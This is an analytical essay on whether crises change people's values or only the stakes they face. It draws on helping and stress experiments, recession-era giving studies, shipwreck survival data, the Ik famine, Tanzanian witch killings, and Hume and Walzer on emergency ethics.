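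Darley and Batson also concluded that the topic of the talk made no significant difference, which is the part of the experiment people most enjoy retelling. Several students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. But students with that topic helped nearly twice as often as the others. *The Good Samaritan Experiment* (2008), a short blog post, warned readers not to rely on the conclusion because it looked wrong given the data. The warning is fair, because a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 percentage points less helping to 54 points more. The experiment therefore can't rule out that thinking about the parable made students much more likely to help. Darley and Batson acknowledged that the results leaned that way.

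The students' religious outlook didn't predict whether they stopped, but it was related to how they helped. Those with strictly orthodox beliefs were more likely to insist on helping even after the man said he was all right, while those who saw religion as a search for meaning tended to take him at his word. Darley and Batson suggest that people decide whether to stop in an instant, so the situation strongly influences them, but have more time to decide how to help, so their character matters more. Because only 16 students helped, this explanation is largely a guess.

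The hurried students' thoughts matter more for the claim about crises than the percentages do. Almost all of them remembered the man afterwards and said that, on reflection, he might have needed help. According to Darley and Batson, some hadn't realized this as they passed, and so never faced a moral choice. Others arrived upset and seemed to have decided not to stop, probably because the experimenter was relying on them to be on time. Both groups may have cared about people in distress as much as they did before they were hurried, but the first didn't apply that value, and the second also had an obligation to the experimenter, which they met instead.

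### Stress and generosity

Psychologists disagree about how stress affects the way people treat others. The older view is that it prepares the body to fight or flee, which makes kindness less likely. The newer "tend and befriend" view is that people under threat look after others and seek company, because a group offers protection. To test these ideas, researchers put volunteers under stress, often by making them speak and do mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly panel. They then have the volunteers share money or decide whether to trust a stranger with it.

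Some of these experiments support the older view. Vinkers and colleagues found that stressed people gave less to charity, and two other teams found that stress made people less trusting. Other experiments support the newer view. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm*, a review, describes an experiment in which men who took a stress test in groups trusted their partners more and shared more money than men who didn't. They were no more willing to take other kinds of risk, so the stress hadn't simply made them reckless. In *Social Value Orientation Moderated the Effect of Acute Stress*, stressed people gave a stranger an average of 37 tokens, while the control group gave 29. The study had about 80 participants, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

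A meta-analysis of 23 studies with 2,197 participants found no overall difference in generosity or cooperation between stressed and control groups, according to the University of Vienna's summary, *New paper on stress and prosocial behaviours published in neuroscience biobehavioral reviews*. Stressed groups scored 0.06 of a standard deviation lower, which would put the average stressed person at about the 48th percentile of the control group. The type of stress, the participants' sex and the delay before the task made no difference. In *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory*, one of the larger single studies, Veszteg, Yamakawa and colleagues (2021) tested 192 volunteers and found no significant effect of stress on altruism, cooperation or nastiness.

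An average near zero could mean that stress has no effect on generosity, or that it raises generosity in some situations and lowers it in others. A newer experiment suggests that the effect depends on who the other person is. *A new study explains why stress makes us both cooperative and defensive* (Setionago, 2026) reports that stressed people may cooperate with potential allies and become more defensive towards those who caused the stress. The researchers compared how participants treated one another with how they treated a member of the panel that had just judged them. Loyalty to one's own side would also help to explain why care for others follows no single pattern in the crisis surveys, since people have different allies in a pandemic, a recession and a war.

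The form of the help may also matter. In most of these experiments, people help by giving up money the researchers have just given them. In *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour*, participants instead earned money through physical effort, for themselves or for somebody else. Stress shifted their effort towards earning for themselves. This task seems closer to helping in a real emergency, where people dig through rubble or carry a neighbour downstairs.

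Few of these experiments test moral judgment, and their results conflict. Starcke and colleagues found more egoistic decisions under stress, but others have found more altruistic ones. The evidence on punishment is also mixed. In one experiment, people saw one person treat another unfairly and could spend money to punish the offender or help the victim. Those who had just held their hands in ice water for three minutes were less willing to punish and more willing to help, according to Scimex's *When under stress we may be more likely to help a victim*. Yet the stressed people who gave away 37 tokens also spent more on punishment than the control group did. The meta-analysis found no reliable effect on punishment either.

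On average, stress doesn't make people meaner, contrary to what we would expect from the crisis claim. But the volunteers knew they were safe and would soon go home, so a month of shelling might affect people differently from three minutes of ice water.

### Imagined and real choices

Another problem with surveys about crises is that they usually ask people what they would do in a situation they aren't in. A calm person can say she would share her last food without having to go hungry.

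A team led by the neuroscientist Oriel FeldmanHall compared answers of this kind with real decisions. Participants could gain money by harming someone else. *What we say and what we do* (2012), an announcement by the team's research unit, MRC CBU, reports that people were significantly more likely to inflict harm when the money and the harm were real than when they were imaginary. The paper of the same title also describes a second study, in which people's answers came closer to how people really behaved as the researchers added detail to the imaginary situation.

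Another experiment found that more people were willing to do harm in order to reduce it when they faced a real choice than when they imagined one, a gap that doesn't show people to be worse than they say. Dries Bostyn and colleagues showed volunteers two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. A machine was about to shock the five, and pressing a button would send the shock to the single mouse instead. (No mouse received a shock.) A separate group of 83 people only imagined the choice. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* reports that the people who imagined it were twice as likely to leave the button alone.

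All the volunteers had earlier filled in a questionnaire about moral dilemmas. Those who preferred to judge actions by their outcomes were more likely to say they would press the button in the imaginary case. In the laboratory, this preference had no detectable relation to whether volunteers pressed it. Hypothetical dilemmas may still measure something closely related to real moral thinking, as the researchers believe, but the questionnaires were little help in predicting who would press the button.

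Taken with the reluctant storytellers, these results make it hard to correct what people say they would do in a crisis. FeldmanHall's participants were more selfish in reality than in imagination, while Bostyn's were readier to step in, so a researcher can't simply mark everyone down by the same amount. FeldmanHall's second study offers a better remedy, which is to add detail to the question. People asked whether they would share food in a famine will probably answer more accurately if they are told how much food there is, who is asking for it and how long their children have gone without.

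### Giving before and during a recession

For *How Did Distributional Preferences Change During the Great Recession?*, Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2015) had students divide money with another person during the economic boom that ended in 2008, then ran identical experiments during the recession that followed. Like Andreoni and Miller's budgets, these choices made it possible to estimate how selfish a person is, meaning how much weight she puts on her own payoff, and how she trades equality against efficiency, meaning a larger total for both people together. If each dollar she gives up is worth three to the other person, someone who cares about efficiency will give more because the total grows, while someone who cares about equality will give less because a small gift makes the two even.

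Students tested during the recession were more selfish than those tested before it, and more willing to sacrifice equality for a larger total. The two groups were made up of different students, but both came from the University of California, Berkeley, where the social and economic mix of students stays largely constant. Fisman and colleagues argue that this makes it less likely that they had recruited a different kind of person. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of the recession from that of other changes over the same period.

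The researchers therefore also simulated a small recession in the laboratory by confronting students with losses. In one version of the paper's abstract, the losses affected students' choices as much as the recession did. Another version, in Jakiela and Kariv's *How did great recession impact social preferences*, describes the effect as modest compared with that of the real downturn. Both versions indicate that a loss alone can make people more selfish, even without job losses or worsening news.

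These findings don't necessarily contradict the rise in benevolence that Sortheix and colleagues found among young Europeans after the same crisis. The Berkeley students were sharing with somebody they didn't know, and a student can become less generous to strangers while becoming more attentive to her brother.

It is harder to say whether the students had come to care less about other people, because the same sum of money matters more to someone who has become poorer. Ten dollars that would buy a round of coffee in a good year may have to cover two days' meals in a bad one. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta-analysis*, similarly reports that people of higher social class are slightly more likely to act generously, based on an analysis of more than 1,100 results. But those people may have been richer all their lives, and someone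 who has just lost an income may react quite differently.

A small model shows how large the effect of becoming poorer could be. Suppose a woman has $40 to spare and a stranger has $20. An experimenter gives her $10 to divide, and she keeps x and gives away y. Suppose also that an extra dollar matters less to a person the more they already have, and that she puts a weight of 0.6 on herself and 0.4 on the stranger. She then chooses the division that makes

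0.6 ln(40 + x) + 0.4 ln(20 + y)

as large as possible, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best she can do is to leave the stranger with 40% of all the money the two of them have between them. That is 40% of $70, or $28, so she gives $8. If she has lost $10 since the last experiment, 40% of the new total is $24 and she gives only $4. Her gift has halved, but the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are exactly what they were.

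The model can also predict that people give more in hard times. If the stranger has lost $10 as well, the total is $50 and his share is $20. Since he has only $10, she gives him the whole $10. So in a recession that hurts everybody, a person with fixed values could become stingier or more generous, depending on whose losses she has in mind.

Real students may ignore their bank balances when they divide an experimenter's money. If so, becoming poorer outside the laboratory should not affect the division, so a change in how much they give would be better evidence that the weights themselves had changed. To find out, researchers would need to know what each student had lost and what she believed the other person had lost.

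## Conduct in shipwreck, famine, disaster and war

Researchers can't stage shipwrecks or famines as experiments, so they rely on evidence such as passenger lists, murder statistics, survivors' accounts and, in one case, the observations of an anthropologist who was living with a mountain people when famine came. The people in these cases faced real danger, but hardly anyone had asked them beforehand what they valued, so researchers have to use their conduct as a proxy for their values.

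### Two liners, three years apart

Shipwrecks are good cases to study because shipping companies kept lists of who was on board and most people today know the rule "women and children first." Women should survive more often than men if men follow the rule, but less often if everyone just tries to get out, since men are stronger on average and can climb a tilting staircase faster.

The Titanic hit an iceberg in April 1912 and took two hours and forty minutes to sink. The Lusitania sank in less than twenty minutes after a German submarine torpedoed it in May 1915. Time's *Titanic vs. Lusitania* describes how Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler compared the two sinkings, using each passenger's age, sex, ticket class and number of accompanying relatives. The ships had carried similar numbers and types of people, which is why Torgler described the sinkings to Science News as "similar to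 a field experiment".

Women were far more likely than men to survive the sinking of the Titanic, but no more likely to survive that of the Lusitania. On the Titanic, 73% of women survived compared with 21% of men, making a woman three and a half times as likely to survive. HeraldNet's *Women and children first?* reports that women had a 53 percent higher probability of surviving, but the gap was about 53 percentage points.

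Frey and colleagues attributed the difference between the ships to how fast they sank. In their account, when a ship sinks quickly, a rush of adrenaline drives people to save themselves. When it sinks slowly, they have time to act on what they have learned about how to treat others. If so, hurry would affect people on a sinking ship much as it may have affected the seminarians in Princeton.

Two ships are a small sample, and these two differed in more than how fast they sank. The researchers noted that people on the Lusitania had probably heard about the Titanic, which may have made them quicker to look after themselves. According to *Every man for himself* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012), the Titanic had lifeboat places for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board, so a man who stepped back gave up a seat that somebody else could use. The Lusitania had 2,605 places for fewer than 2,000 people,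 but it was leaning heavily and still moving, and the crew struggled to get the boats into the water, so a man who stepped back might have helped nobody. In their *Correction for "Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms"*, Frey and colleagues also acknowledged that they had already published much of the Titanic half of the result elsewhere.

### Sixteen more ships

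Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson, economists at Uppsala University, tested the same ideas on a much larger set of wrecks. Their article *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (2012) covers 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011 and more than 15,000 people. *Every man for himself* is an earlier version with a short history of each ship. The table gives survival rates for eight of the 18 disasters. "Women" includes girls, and "men" includes boys and male crew.

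| | Women | Men | Passengers | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1873 | 0% | 52% | 33% | 91% |
| Titanic, 1912 | 73% | 21% | 38% | 24% |
| Empress of Ireland, 1914 | 11% | 40% | 21% | 59% |
| Lusitania, 1915 | 37% | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Principessa Mafalda, 1927 | 73% | 74% | 70% | 87% |
| Vestris, 1928 | 24% | 65% | 41% | 70% |
| Princess Victoria, 1953 | 0% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| Estonia, 1994 | 5% | 22% | 12% | 20% |

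Women had a clear survival advantage on just two of the 18 ships, the Titanic and HMS Birkenhead. Women made up only 1.4% of the passengers on the Birkenhead, which ran aground off South Africa in 1852. Women had a clear disadvantage on eleven ships, and on the other five the difference was too small to be sure of.

On the 16 ships other than the Titanic and the Lusitania, women were 16.7 percentage points less likely to survive than men on the same ship. The gap falls to 12.6 points after accounting for the crew, who were mostly men and survived more often than the passengers. Elinder and Erixson write that women survived only about half as often as men, but the gap was smaller among passengers, with 27% of the women and 37% of the men surviving. Children had the lowest survival rate, 15%, although only nine of the passenger lists distinguish them from adults.

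Crews generally fared well. On the same 16 ships, 61% of the crew survived, as did seven of the 16 captains. The Titanic's crew survived less often than its passengers overall, but more often than its adult male passengers, of whom 17% survived. The second comparison is fairer because most of the crew were men.

The larger set of shipwrecks does not support the explanation based on time. Elinder and Erixson used a cutoff of 30 minutes between quick and slow sinkings for a ship of average size, and raised or lowered it with the number of people on board. Six of the 16 ships sank quickly and ten slowly, and women were at a similar disadvantage in both groups. The Principessa Mafalda took over four hours to sink off Brazil, much longer than the Titanic, and women had no advantage there.

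The captain's orders may matter more. The Titanic's captain ordered his officers to put women and children first, and some officers reportedly shot at men who disobeyed. A man who stepped back from a lifeboat may have been considerate or afraid of the officers. When Elinder and Erixson tested all their explanations together, women's chances of survival relative to men's were 9.6 percentage points better on ships where the captain had given such an order.

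That estimate rests on three of the 16 ships. When the researchers left the competing explanations out of the test, the order's effect shrank to 1.9 points and was not statistically significant. Their classification is also debatable. They count the Lusitania as a ship with the order, although they found no sign that anybody enforced it. They count the Danish emigrant ship Norge as a ship without one, although according to their working paper its captain gave the same order in 1904, also with no sign of enforcement. Only 10% of the women on the Norge survived, against 29% of the men, so reclassifying it would probably weaken the effect.

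### Who could reach a boat

Elinder and Erixson conclude that "every man for himself" best describes how people behave in shipwrecks, but their own histories of the ships suggest that people's behavior was more complicated.

On the Atlantic, the single women slept in the stern and the families amidships, and water flooded both almost at once. The single men slept in the bow and had longer to get out. All 235 people whom the researchers could identify as women died, apparently because of where the company had put their beds. (The lists don't reveal the sex of another 80 passengers, of whom 40 survived.)

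Putting women first could even kill them. As the Vestris was sinking in a storm, the crew put women and children in separate lifeboats from the men. One boat was damaged and sank when it reached the water, and two were still hanging from the ship's side when the ship went down. None of the 12 children survived, and few of the women did. On the Princess Victoria, a lifeboat carrying mostly women and children smashed against the hull and threw them all into the sea. From survival rates alone, a researcher would count both ships as evidence that the men had put themselves first.

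High survival among the crew can be misleading in the same way, since it doesn't always mean they acted selfishly. When the Empress of Ireland collided with another ship at about two in the morning, most passengers were asleep below. The crew were awake because the captain had seen the collision coming and called all hands on deck. The official inquiry found no selfishness or cowardice among the crew.

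Some crews behaved badly. Forty of the 42 people in the first lifeboat to leave the Principessa Mafalda were reportedly crew members, and they did not go back for anyone after reaching the rescue ships. Some of the Morro Castle's crew left the burning ship by lifeboat before the evacuation began.

The larger set shows that women could seldom count on "women and children first" to save them. It is weaker evidence that danger made men abandon the rule, because many of them may never have held it, and the notion became widespread only after the Titanic sank. An emigrant who climbed into the rigging of the Atlantic in 1873 may have been acting on the same values he had when he boarded.

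### Hunger among the Ik

A shipwreck is over in hours. A famine lasts for months, so people in one have to decide again and again whether to share.

The best-known description of people in a famine comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who worked among the Ik of north-eastern Uganda between 1964 and 1967. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues, 2020) recounts what he wrote about them in *The Mountain People* (1972). Turnbull called the Ik unfriendly, uncharitable and "loveless", reported that they abandoned children, and believed that scarcity had given them a culture of selfishness. He found this culture so repellent that he proposed rounding up the Ik and settling them in groups of about ten in distant parts of Uganda, so that it would disappear. The book reached a wide audience, and the Royal Shakespeare Company performed a play based on it.

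The linguist Bernd Heine, who did fieldwork among the Ik in early 1983, found so little of what Turnbull described that he sometimes thought he was dealing with "an entirely different people". He also criticised Turnbull's methods and listed many errors in his book. The Ik had been through another famine and a cholera epidemic in 1981, so if hunger had permanently ruined their way of life, Heine should have seen the signs.

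Cathryn Townsend, the lead researcher of the 2020 study, lived among the Ik during 2016 and returned in each of the next two years. She saw households routinely share food, water, clothing, money and home-brewed beer. The Ik have a saying that it is good to share, and by sharing they usually mean giving to someone in need. Many also believe in Earth spirits that bring misfortune to the stingy. The Ik consider it customary to share more in the dry months, which they call the hunger season. One man explained that someone who keeps his granary to himself will run out of food anyway, and then nobody will help him.

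Townsend and colleagues also ran an experiment with 120 adults from 18 villages. Each received twenty coins, together worth about a day's wage, and decided how many to give to an unnamed member of the community. A quarter of the participants heard only these instructions. Another group also heard that the recipient was in need, a third first answered questions about the Earth spirits, and a fourth did both.

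People who heard only the basic instructions gave 23% on average, or between four and five coins. Only the group with both additions gave significantly more. Townsend and colleagues compared the 23% with 17 similar studies from around the world, in which people gave 35% on average. From the spread of those results, they calculated that they would expect the average in another similar study to fall between 19% and 52%.

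Townsend and colleagues describe giving among the Ik as on a par with the rest of the world, which slightly overstates it. The amount the Ik gave is near the bottom of a very wide range, and the most common choice in all four groups was to give nothing. But cash is scarce in the area, people need it for medical treatment, and handing coins to someone unseen is very different from bringing a neighbour a pot of maize. People in other small societies who share food freely also give little in this game. The experiment is decent evidence that the Ik are not unusually selfish today, though the sample was small and consisted of whoever was in the village when Townsend visited.

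None of this shows how the Ik behaved in 1966, which they still remember as a terrible famine year. Townsend and colleagues think that Turnbull may well have seen the selfishness he described, but mistook the effects of starvation for a culture. In their view, people had become physically unable to cooperate, and became generous again when they had enough to share. They point out that some people in Ireland ate human flesh during the famine of the 1840s, and nobody concludes that Irish culture encourages cannibalism.

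That is a much better explanation than Turnbull's, but it also relies on his account. If his methods were as poor as Heine thought, the collapse may have been less complete than Turnbull reported. Nobody measured Ik generosity before the famine, and most of the adults who played Townsend's game, whose average age was 34, were born after it. Their results show that the norm survived or came back in the community, but not that any one person dropped it and took it up again.

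The contrast between the hunger season and the famine fits poorly with the idea that generosity simply falls as want increases. In an ordinary lean season, a household that gives away some maize can expect help when its own granary is empty. When every granary is empty, no household has food to give or return. Mencius said that most young men turn vicious when the crops fail, but among the Ik this seems to depend on how severe the failure is.

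### Bad rains in Tanzania

Turnbull studied one people during one famine. Edward Miguel, an economist at Berkeley, compared many good and bad years. His *Poverty and Witch Killing* (2005) examined murders in rural Tanzania and used years of far too much or too little rain to identify when families had lost income. Because nobody controls the rain, the comparison works somewhat like random assignment. A simple comparison of rich and poor villages could reflect other differences between them, such as the villagers' character.

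Droughts and floods both led to many more killings of people accused of witchcraft. Most victims were elderly women, and the killers were usually relatives. Other murders did not increase.

The extra killings fell on a group who ate from the family's stores and whom other people already suspected. If hardship made people more violent in general, fatal fights over land, drink and debts should have increased too. According to a press release on the Poverty Action Lab's website, Miguel attributes the choice of victims to economic pressure and the low standing of women. He also found that more baby girls died after years of bad rain, which suggests that families in trouble were choosing whom to look after.

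One objection is that extreme weather may do more than reduce income. Someone who believes that witches control the weather may take a drought as evidence that his aunt is a witch. He could then kill her to protect his family, even if he is no poorer than the year before and cares about his family as much as ever. Miguel's result would still show that a crisis leads to killings, but not whether hunger or belief is the main cause.

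The belief that old women cause bad years at least seems to shape what form the violence takes. The Ik also believe that unseen powers cause misfortune, but they think those powers punish people who refuse to share. Where people blame old women instead, the same kind of hardship can lead to violence rather than sharing.

Such killings are also rare, though appalling. The Tanzanian government reported 3,072 between 1970 and 1988, or about 160 a year. More than two-thirds were in the west of the country, where courts convicted just seven people. Families therefore had little to fear from the law if they killed a grandmother in a bad year, but almost none did.

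### Fires, crushes and gunmen

Researchers who have interviewed survivors of many kinds of disaster mostly report that people supported one another, although many people expect a crowd in danger to panic and trample the weak. According to *Nature and determinants of social actions during a mass shooting*, supportive behaviour is more common than antisocial behaviour, even when people's lives are at risk. People reassure one another, help the injured and pass on information.

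It is less clear why, but one explanation is that everyday norms, including ordinary courtesies, still apply. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, a review of this research, gives two examples. In a crowd crush at a concert by The Who, men tried to help women more than women tried to help men. In a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, people gave more help to the elderly and infirm than to the able-bodied.

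However, some survivors risked their lives for strangers, which no everyday norm requires. The study of the mass shooting therefore also considers whether frightened people, like other frightened mammals, seek company instead of fleeing alone. That explains why people held on to one another, but clinging to someone isn't the same as helping them, and it can hinder escape through a narrow exit. The review adds that people may work out new norms during the emergency, and that they stay with those they know and help them even at risk to themselves.

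Elinder and Erixson found that shipwreck passengers travelling in a group were less likely to survive than those travelling alone, which is some evidence that people went back for their relatives. On the Morro Castle, however, both kinds of passenger survived at about the same rate.

The concert also suggests that survival figures from shipwrecks may miss failed attempts to help. We know that men in the crush tried to help women because survivors described it. If a man on the Estonia tried to pull a woman up a flooded staircase and both drowned, the passenger list would show only two deaths. Survivors of the Estonia did report people helping others out of the water and into life rafts at obvious risk to themselves, although 5% of the women on board survived.

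Help and selfishness often occur in the same disaster. When the Soviet liner Admiral Nakhimov sank in seven minutes in 1986, some passengers tried to rescue others, and some tried to save themselves at other people's expense. Passengers on the Principessa Mafalda, who had four hours, reportedly looted and fought over valuables. Italian law did not allow the ship's officers to carry guns. The extra time gave people the chance to behave worse, which is the opposite of what Frey and colleagues' explanation predicts.

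Solidarity in a fire is weak evidence of solidarity in a famine. Helping someone out of a building may be extremely dangerous, but it is over in minutes. A family that shares food in a famine has to keep finding meals for itself afterward.

### Under attack

In war, people face an enemy as well as danger. Neighbours facing a raid have a reason to cooperate, at least against the raiders, whereas hunger gives every household a reason to keep its own food.

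Outside pastoralists have raided Ik villages for decades. The Ik surround their villages with wooden palisades that have passages for escaping down the mountainside. The raids became more dangerous as guns spread through the region in the second half of the twentieth century. Townsend and colleagues describe how the Ik take in people who have fled. After repeated attacks forced the people of Lokinene to leave their village, they joined another, and the two groups now live as one village.

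This help follows kinship ties but also extends beyond them. The Ik feel most obliged to friends and to members of their parents' and in-laws' clans, but they believe that any Ik in serious need of a home should get one. They also permanently took in a widow and her baby daughter from the Turkana, one of the peoples who raid them, after the two had lost the rest of their family to disease and cattle raiding. This one case is weak evidence about how people treat their enemies, especially since the widow was no threat to anyone. The coin experiment provides no further evidence on this, because the recipient was always another member of the community.

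In the shipwrecks, people of the same nationality as the ship were no more likely to survive than foreigners, which suggests that crews did not put their own countrymen first. But people on a ship share the same danger and have no enemy on board. Corcyra, as Thucydides described it, was a harder case because the war divided the town, so standing by one's own side meant killing neighbours.

In war, as on a ship, a few people in charge may decide who gets help. Elinder and Erixson cite research on the evacuation of civilians during the Balkan wars of the 1990s, where leaders' preferences seem to have affected who survived. A man who stayed behind while his wife boarded a bus may have given her his place or been refused one, so the outcome alone doesn't show what he valued. Surveys like those from Israel and Ukraine record what people said they cared about during a war, but not whom they helped.

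### What the records leave out

People's choices reveal their preferences only to someone who knows what the alternatives were, as Andreoni and Miller did with their students. Torgler believes that real disasters have an advantage over questionnaires and laboratory studies because people's "true preferences are revealed", but nobody knows what most of the passengers on the Estonia could have done. Only about 300 of the 989 people on board seem to have reached the boat deck, and the death of someone trapped in a corridor doesn't show what that person preferred.

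The people who could say most about a disaster often die in it, and the accounts survivors give can make people look kinder than they were. A man who gives up his seat in a lifeboat will probably die, but the woman who took it can describe what he did. Someone who pushed her aside may also live, and has every reason to keep quiet. Survivors' accounts can also miss sacrifices that nobody lived to report, and there is no way to tell which error is larger.

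The best-known cases are unusual. Elinder and Erixson started from an almanac's list of 152 notable shipwrecks and kept those for which they could find the sex of both the survivors and the dead. They warn that British and American ships are probably overrepresented. They lacked the information to include two of the deadliest wrecks in recent history, the Philippine ferry Doña Paz, with more than 4,000 dead, and the Senegalese ferry Le Joola, with more than 1,800. The Ik became famous, and the subject of a play, because of what Turnbull said they did during a drought. A village that shared its food in the same drought would not have drawn that attention.

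Even a complete record of what people did would not show what they valued. If an Ik mother had refused food to a neighbour's child in 1966, Turnbull could not have told by watching her whether she had stopped caring about the child or had only enough to feed her own.

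## Whether crises change values or only what they require

An Ik mother who refuses food to a neighbour's child may no longer care about others, or her granary may be empty. She may also wrongly believe that the neighbour has hidden grain, or think she ought to share but be too hungry and exhausted to do it.

When people behave differently in a crisis, there are four possible explanations. The stakes may have changed while the weight they give each value stayed the same. Those weights may have changed. Their beliefs may have changed, about the threat or about what other people are doing. Or they may have failed to act on values they still held.

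Strictly speaking, a person's values change only when the weight she gives them changes. If a crisis changes only the stakes, she may be acting on a conditional value, one that requires different actions in different circumstances, so her conduct can change while the value stays the same.

### Pushing ahead in a queue

A small model shows how to separate changed stakes from changed weights. Suppose a woman cares half as much about what happens to other people as about what happens to her, so her weight on others is 0.5. Pushing ahead in the queue at a bakery would gain her 1 and cost the people behind her 3 in total. To her, pushing is worth

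1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5,

so she waits. Later she has to get out of a burning building. Pushing ahead now gains her 10 and costs the others 10, so it is worth

10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5,

and she pushes. Anyone who saw her on both occasions might think that the fire had made her selfish, but her weight on others is still 0.5.

If the fire had cut her weight to 0.2, she would still have pushed in the building. But she would now push at the bakery too, because pushing there would be worth 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4.

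In general, she pushes if the weight she gives others is lower than her gain divided by their loss. This ratio is 1/3 at the bakery and 1 in the fire. Everyone who cares even slightly less about others than about themselves will therefore push in the fire, so a researcher watching them can't tell a weight of 0.9 from a weight of 0.1. Researchers can learn more from small choices if they offer them during the crisis, with the same stakes as before it.

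One small choice is not enough, though. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 would go unnoticed at the bakery because both weights are above 1/3. In a queue where the others lose 2.2 if she pushes, she would wait with a weight of 0.5 but push with a weight of 0.4. Researchers would need a range of choices, much like the budgets that Andreoni and Miller gave their students.

A test of whether a crisis has changed someone's values also needs stakes that stay small during the crisis. A place in a bread queue may be worth a few minutes in an ordinary week but a meal in a siege. The finding that Berkeley students gave less during the recession may have the same problem, if ten dollars had come to matter more to them. A better test would use something the crisis hasn't made scarce. It would also have the same sort of people waiting behind the person both times, because she may care less about strangers than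 before but just as much about her neighbours.

### False beliefs and regret

A change in beliefs can also make the woman push at the bakery. Suppose she hears that everybody there has started pushing. If she waits, another pusher will take her place, so the patient people behind her will gain very little. She may now think that pushing harms them by only 1. Pushing is then worth 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so she pushes, even though she still gives their losses a weight of 0.5.

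If the rumour is false, researchers can find out why she pushed by telling her the truth. If she pushed only because she believed the rumour, she should go back to waiting once she learns that the others are waiting. If her weight has fallen to 0.2, the correction will make no difference. In a real emergency, researchers could randomly choose some people to receive accurate information before others, and compare what they do. Correcting people's beliefs is also much easier to justify than frightening them.

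Conservation values rose most among the Australians who worried most about the virus, so part of the change may also have come from their beliefs about the danger.

It is harder to tell whether somebody has failed to act on her values. Regret is the obvious sign, because a woman who pushed only because the stakes were high should be willing to do the same again. But she may regret pushing because she cared less about other people during the fire than she does now, in which case her values did change for a while. She may also have learned that somebody fell on the stairs, and regret the result without thinking she decided wrongly. It is better to ask whether she would want to act differently if she were back in the building, knowing only what she knew then.

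Evidence gathered at the time is even better because it doesn't depend on memory. Some of Darley and Batson's hurried seminarians arrived upset, a sign of conflict. Researchers could also give people an extra minute or a reminder, without changing the stakes or telling them anything new. If that made them wait, they probably still held the value and had failed to apply it.

| Explanation | Ordinary queue during the crisis | After someone corrects false beliefs | Looking back |
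|---|---|---|---|
| The stakes changed | Waits, as before | No change | Would do the same again |
| The weights changed | Pushes | No change | Defends it, unless the weights have recovered |
| Beliefs changed | Depends on which beliefs | Goes back to waiting | Regrets the mistake |
| Failed to act on values | May wait or push | No change | Thinks she did wrong, even given what she knew |

The line between changed weights and a failure to act isn't always sharp. If fear makes the woman care less about others for ten minutes, we could call this a brief change in her values or a failure to act on her lasting ones. The facts are the same either way, so the choice depends on whether we count her frightened judgments as much as her calm ones. The philosopher John Rawls set aside judgments people make when frightened. But if she still cares less about others a month after the fire, her values have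 changed by any reasonable definition.

### Hume on famine and shipwreck

The table shows what a person values, not whether she did anything wrong. Some philosophers have argued that morality itself requires different things in an emergency. In *Of Justice*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that rules of justice, such as those about property and promises, bind people only because they are useful. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would bother with property, just as nobody bothers to own the air.

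Hume then imagines the opposite, a society so short of necessities that thrift and hard work cannot keep most people alive. Respecting property would no longer preserve order or save anyone, so the rules lapse. After a shipwreck, a man may seize whatever will keep him afloat, whoever owned it. Ordinary life falls between these extremes, with too little for everyone to take what they like but enough to make the rules worth keeping.

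In Hume's account, extreme need can "suspend" the obligation altogether, so the owner of a floating plank has no claim for the man's life to outweigh. This goes further than the queue model, in which the burden on other people always counts for something.

Hume still limits what people may do then. They may use whatever means prudence suggests or "humanity" permits, and elsewhere in the essay he treats humanity as a duty separate from justice, one we would owe even to creatures too weak to have a claim of justice against us. Presumably the man may take a stranger's plank from the water but has good reason not to drag the stranger off it.

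Fairness also persists in Hume's example of a famine. He asks whether it would be criminal for starving people, with no government over them, to take bread by force and divide it equally, and he clearly expects the answer to be no. They have dropped the rule about property but are following one about equal shares.

The weak point is the assumption that rules stop being useful when many people are about to die, because some rules may become more useful. A crew can load lifeboats faster if people queue, and the Ik consider it customary to share more in the hunger season. By Hume's own reasoning, people could have a stronger obligation to queue and share in an emergency, even as their obligation to respect property weakens.

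Hume's other example depends on how people behave rather than how much they have. A good man who falls among violent robbers, far from any law, must take the nearest sword, no matter whose it is, and look after himself, because being just no longer protects him or anybody else. This reasoning applies only if he is right about the robbers. Many people wrongly expect crowds to panic in a disaster. A man who arms himself because of a rumour may be among neighbours who would have helped him, and they may take him for a robber when they see the sword.

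### Supreme emergency

Hume thought that war suspends justice between the two sides and replaces it with the laws of war, which both find useful. If the enemy ignores those laws, he argued, a civilised nation must ignore them too. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, proposed a much narrower exception, which he called "supreme emergency". According to *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, it applies only when a country is the victim of aggression, is about to lose, and faces a catastrophic defeat, with extreme and widespread violations of basic human rights. The country may then break rules it would normally have to obey, including the ban on attacking civilians. A common example is Britain's bombing of German cities in the early 1940s.

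All three conditions concern the situation, so a government could obey the ban one year, break it the next and obey it again the year after without changing its values. Primoratz explains in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that some just war theorists consider the protection of civilians absolute, while others allow exceptions only in extreme circumstances.

Ordinary people may be less strict than either group. In Guzmán and colleagues' imaginary war, the country that could bomb civilians was certain to win, so Walzer's exception couldn't apply. Yet most respondents accepted at least once that some civilians should be killed to save soldiers, so they apparently thought this could be justified even without the threat of defeat.

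*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* raises the possibility that a country's enemies could use the same argument. Walzer's first condition should rule out aggressors, but governments that start wars often believe, or at least claim, that someone else started them. A government that wrongly believes it is the victim could bomb civilians while thinking it is following Walzer's rule.

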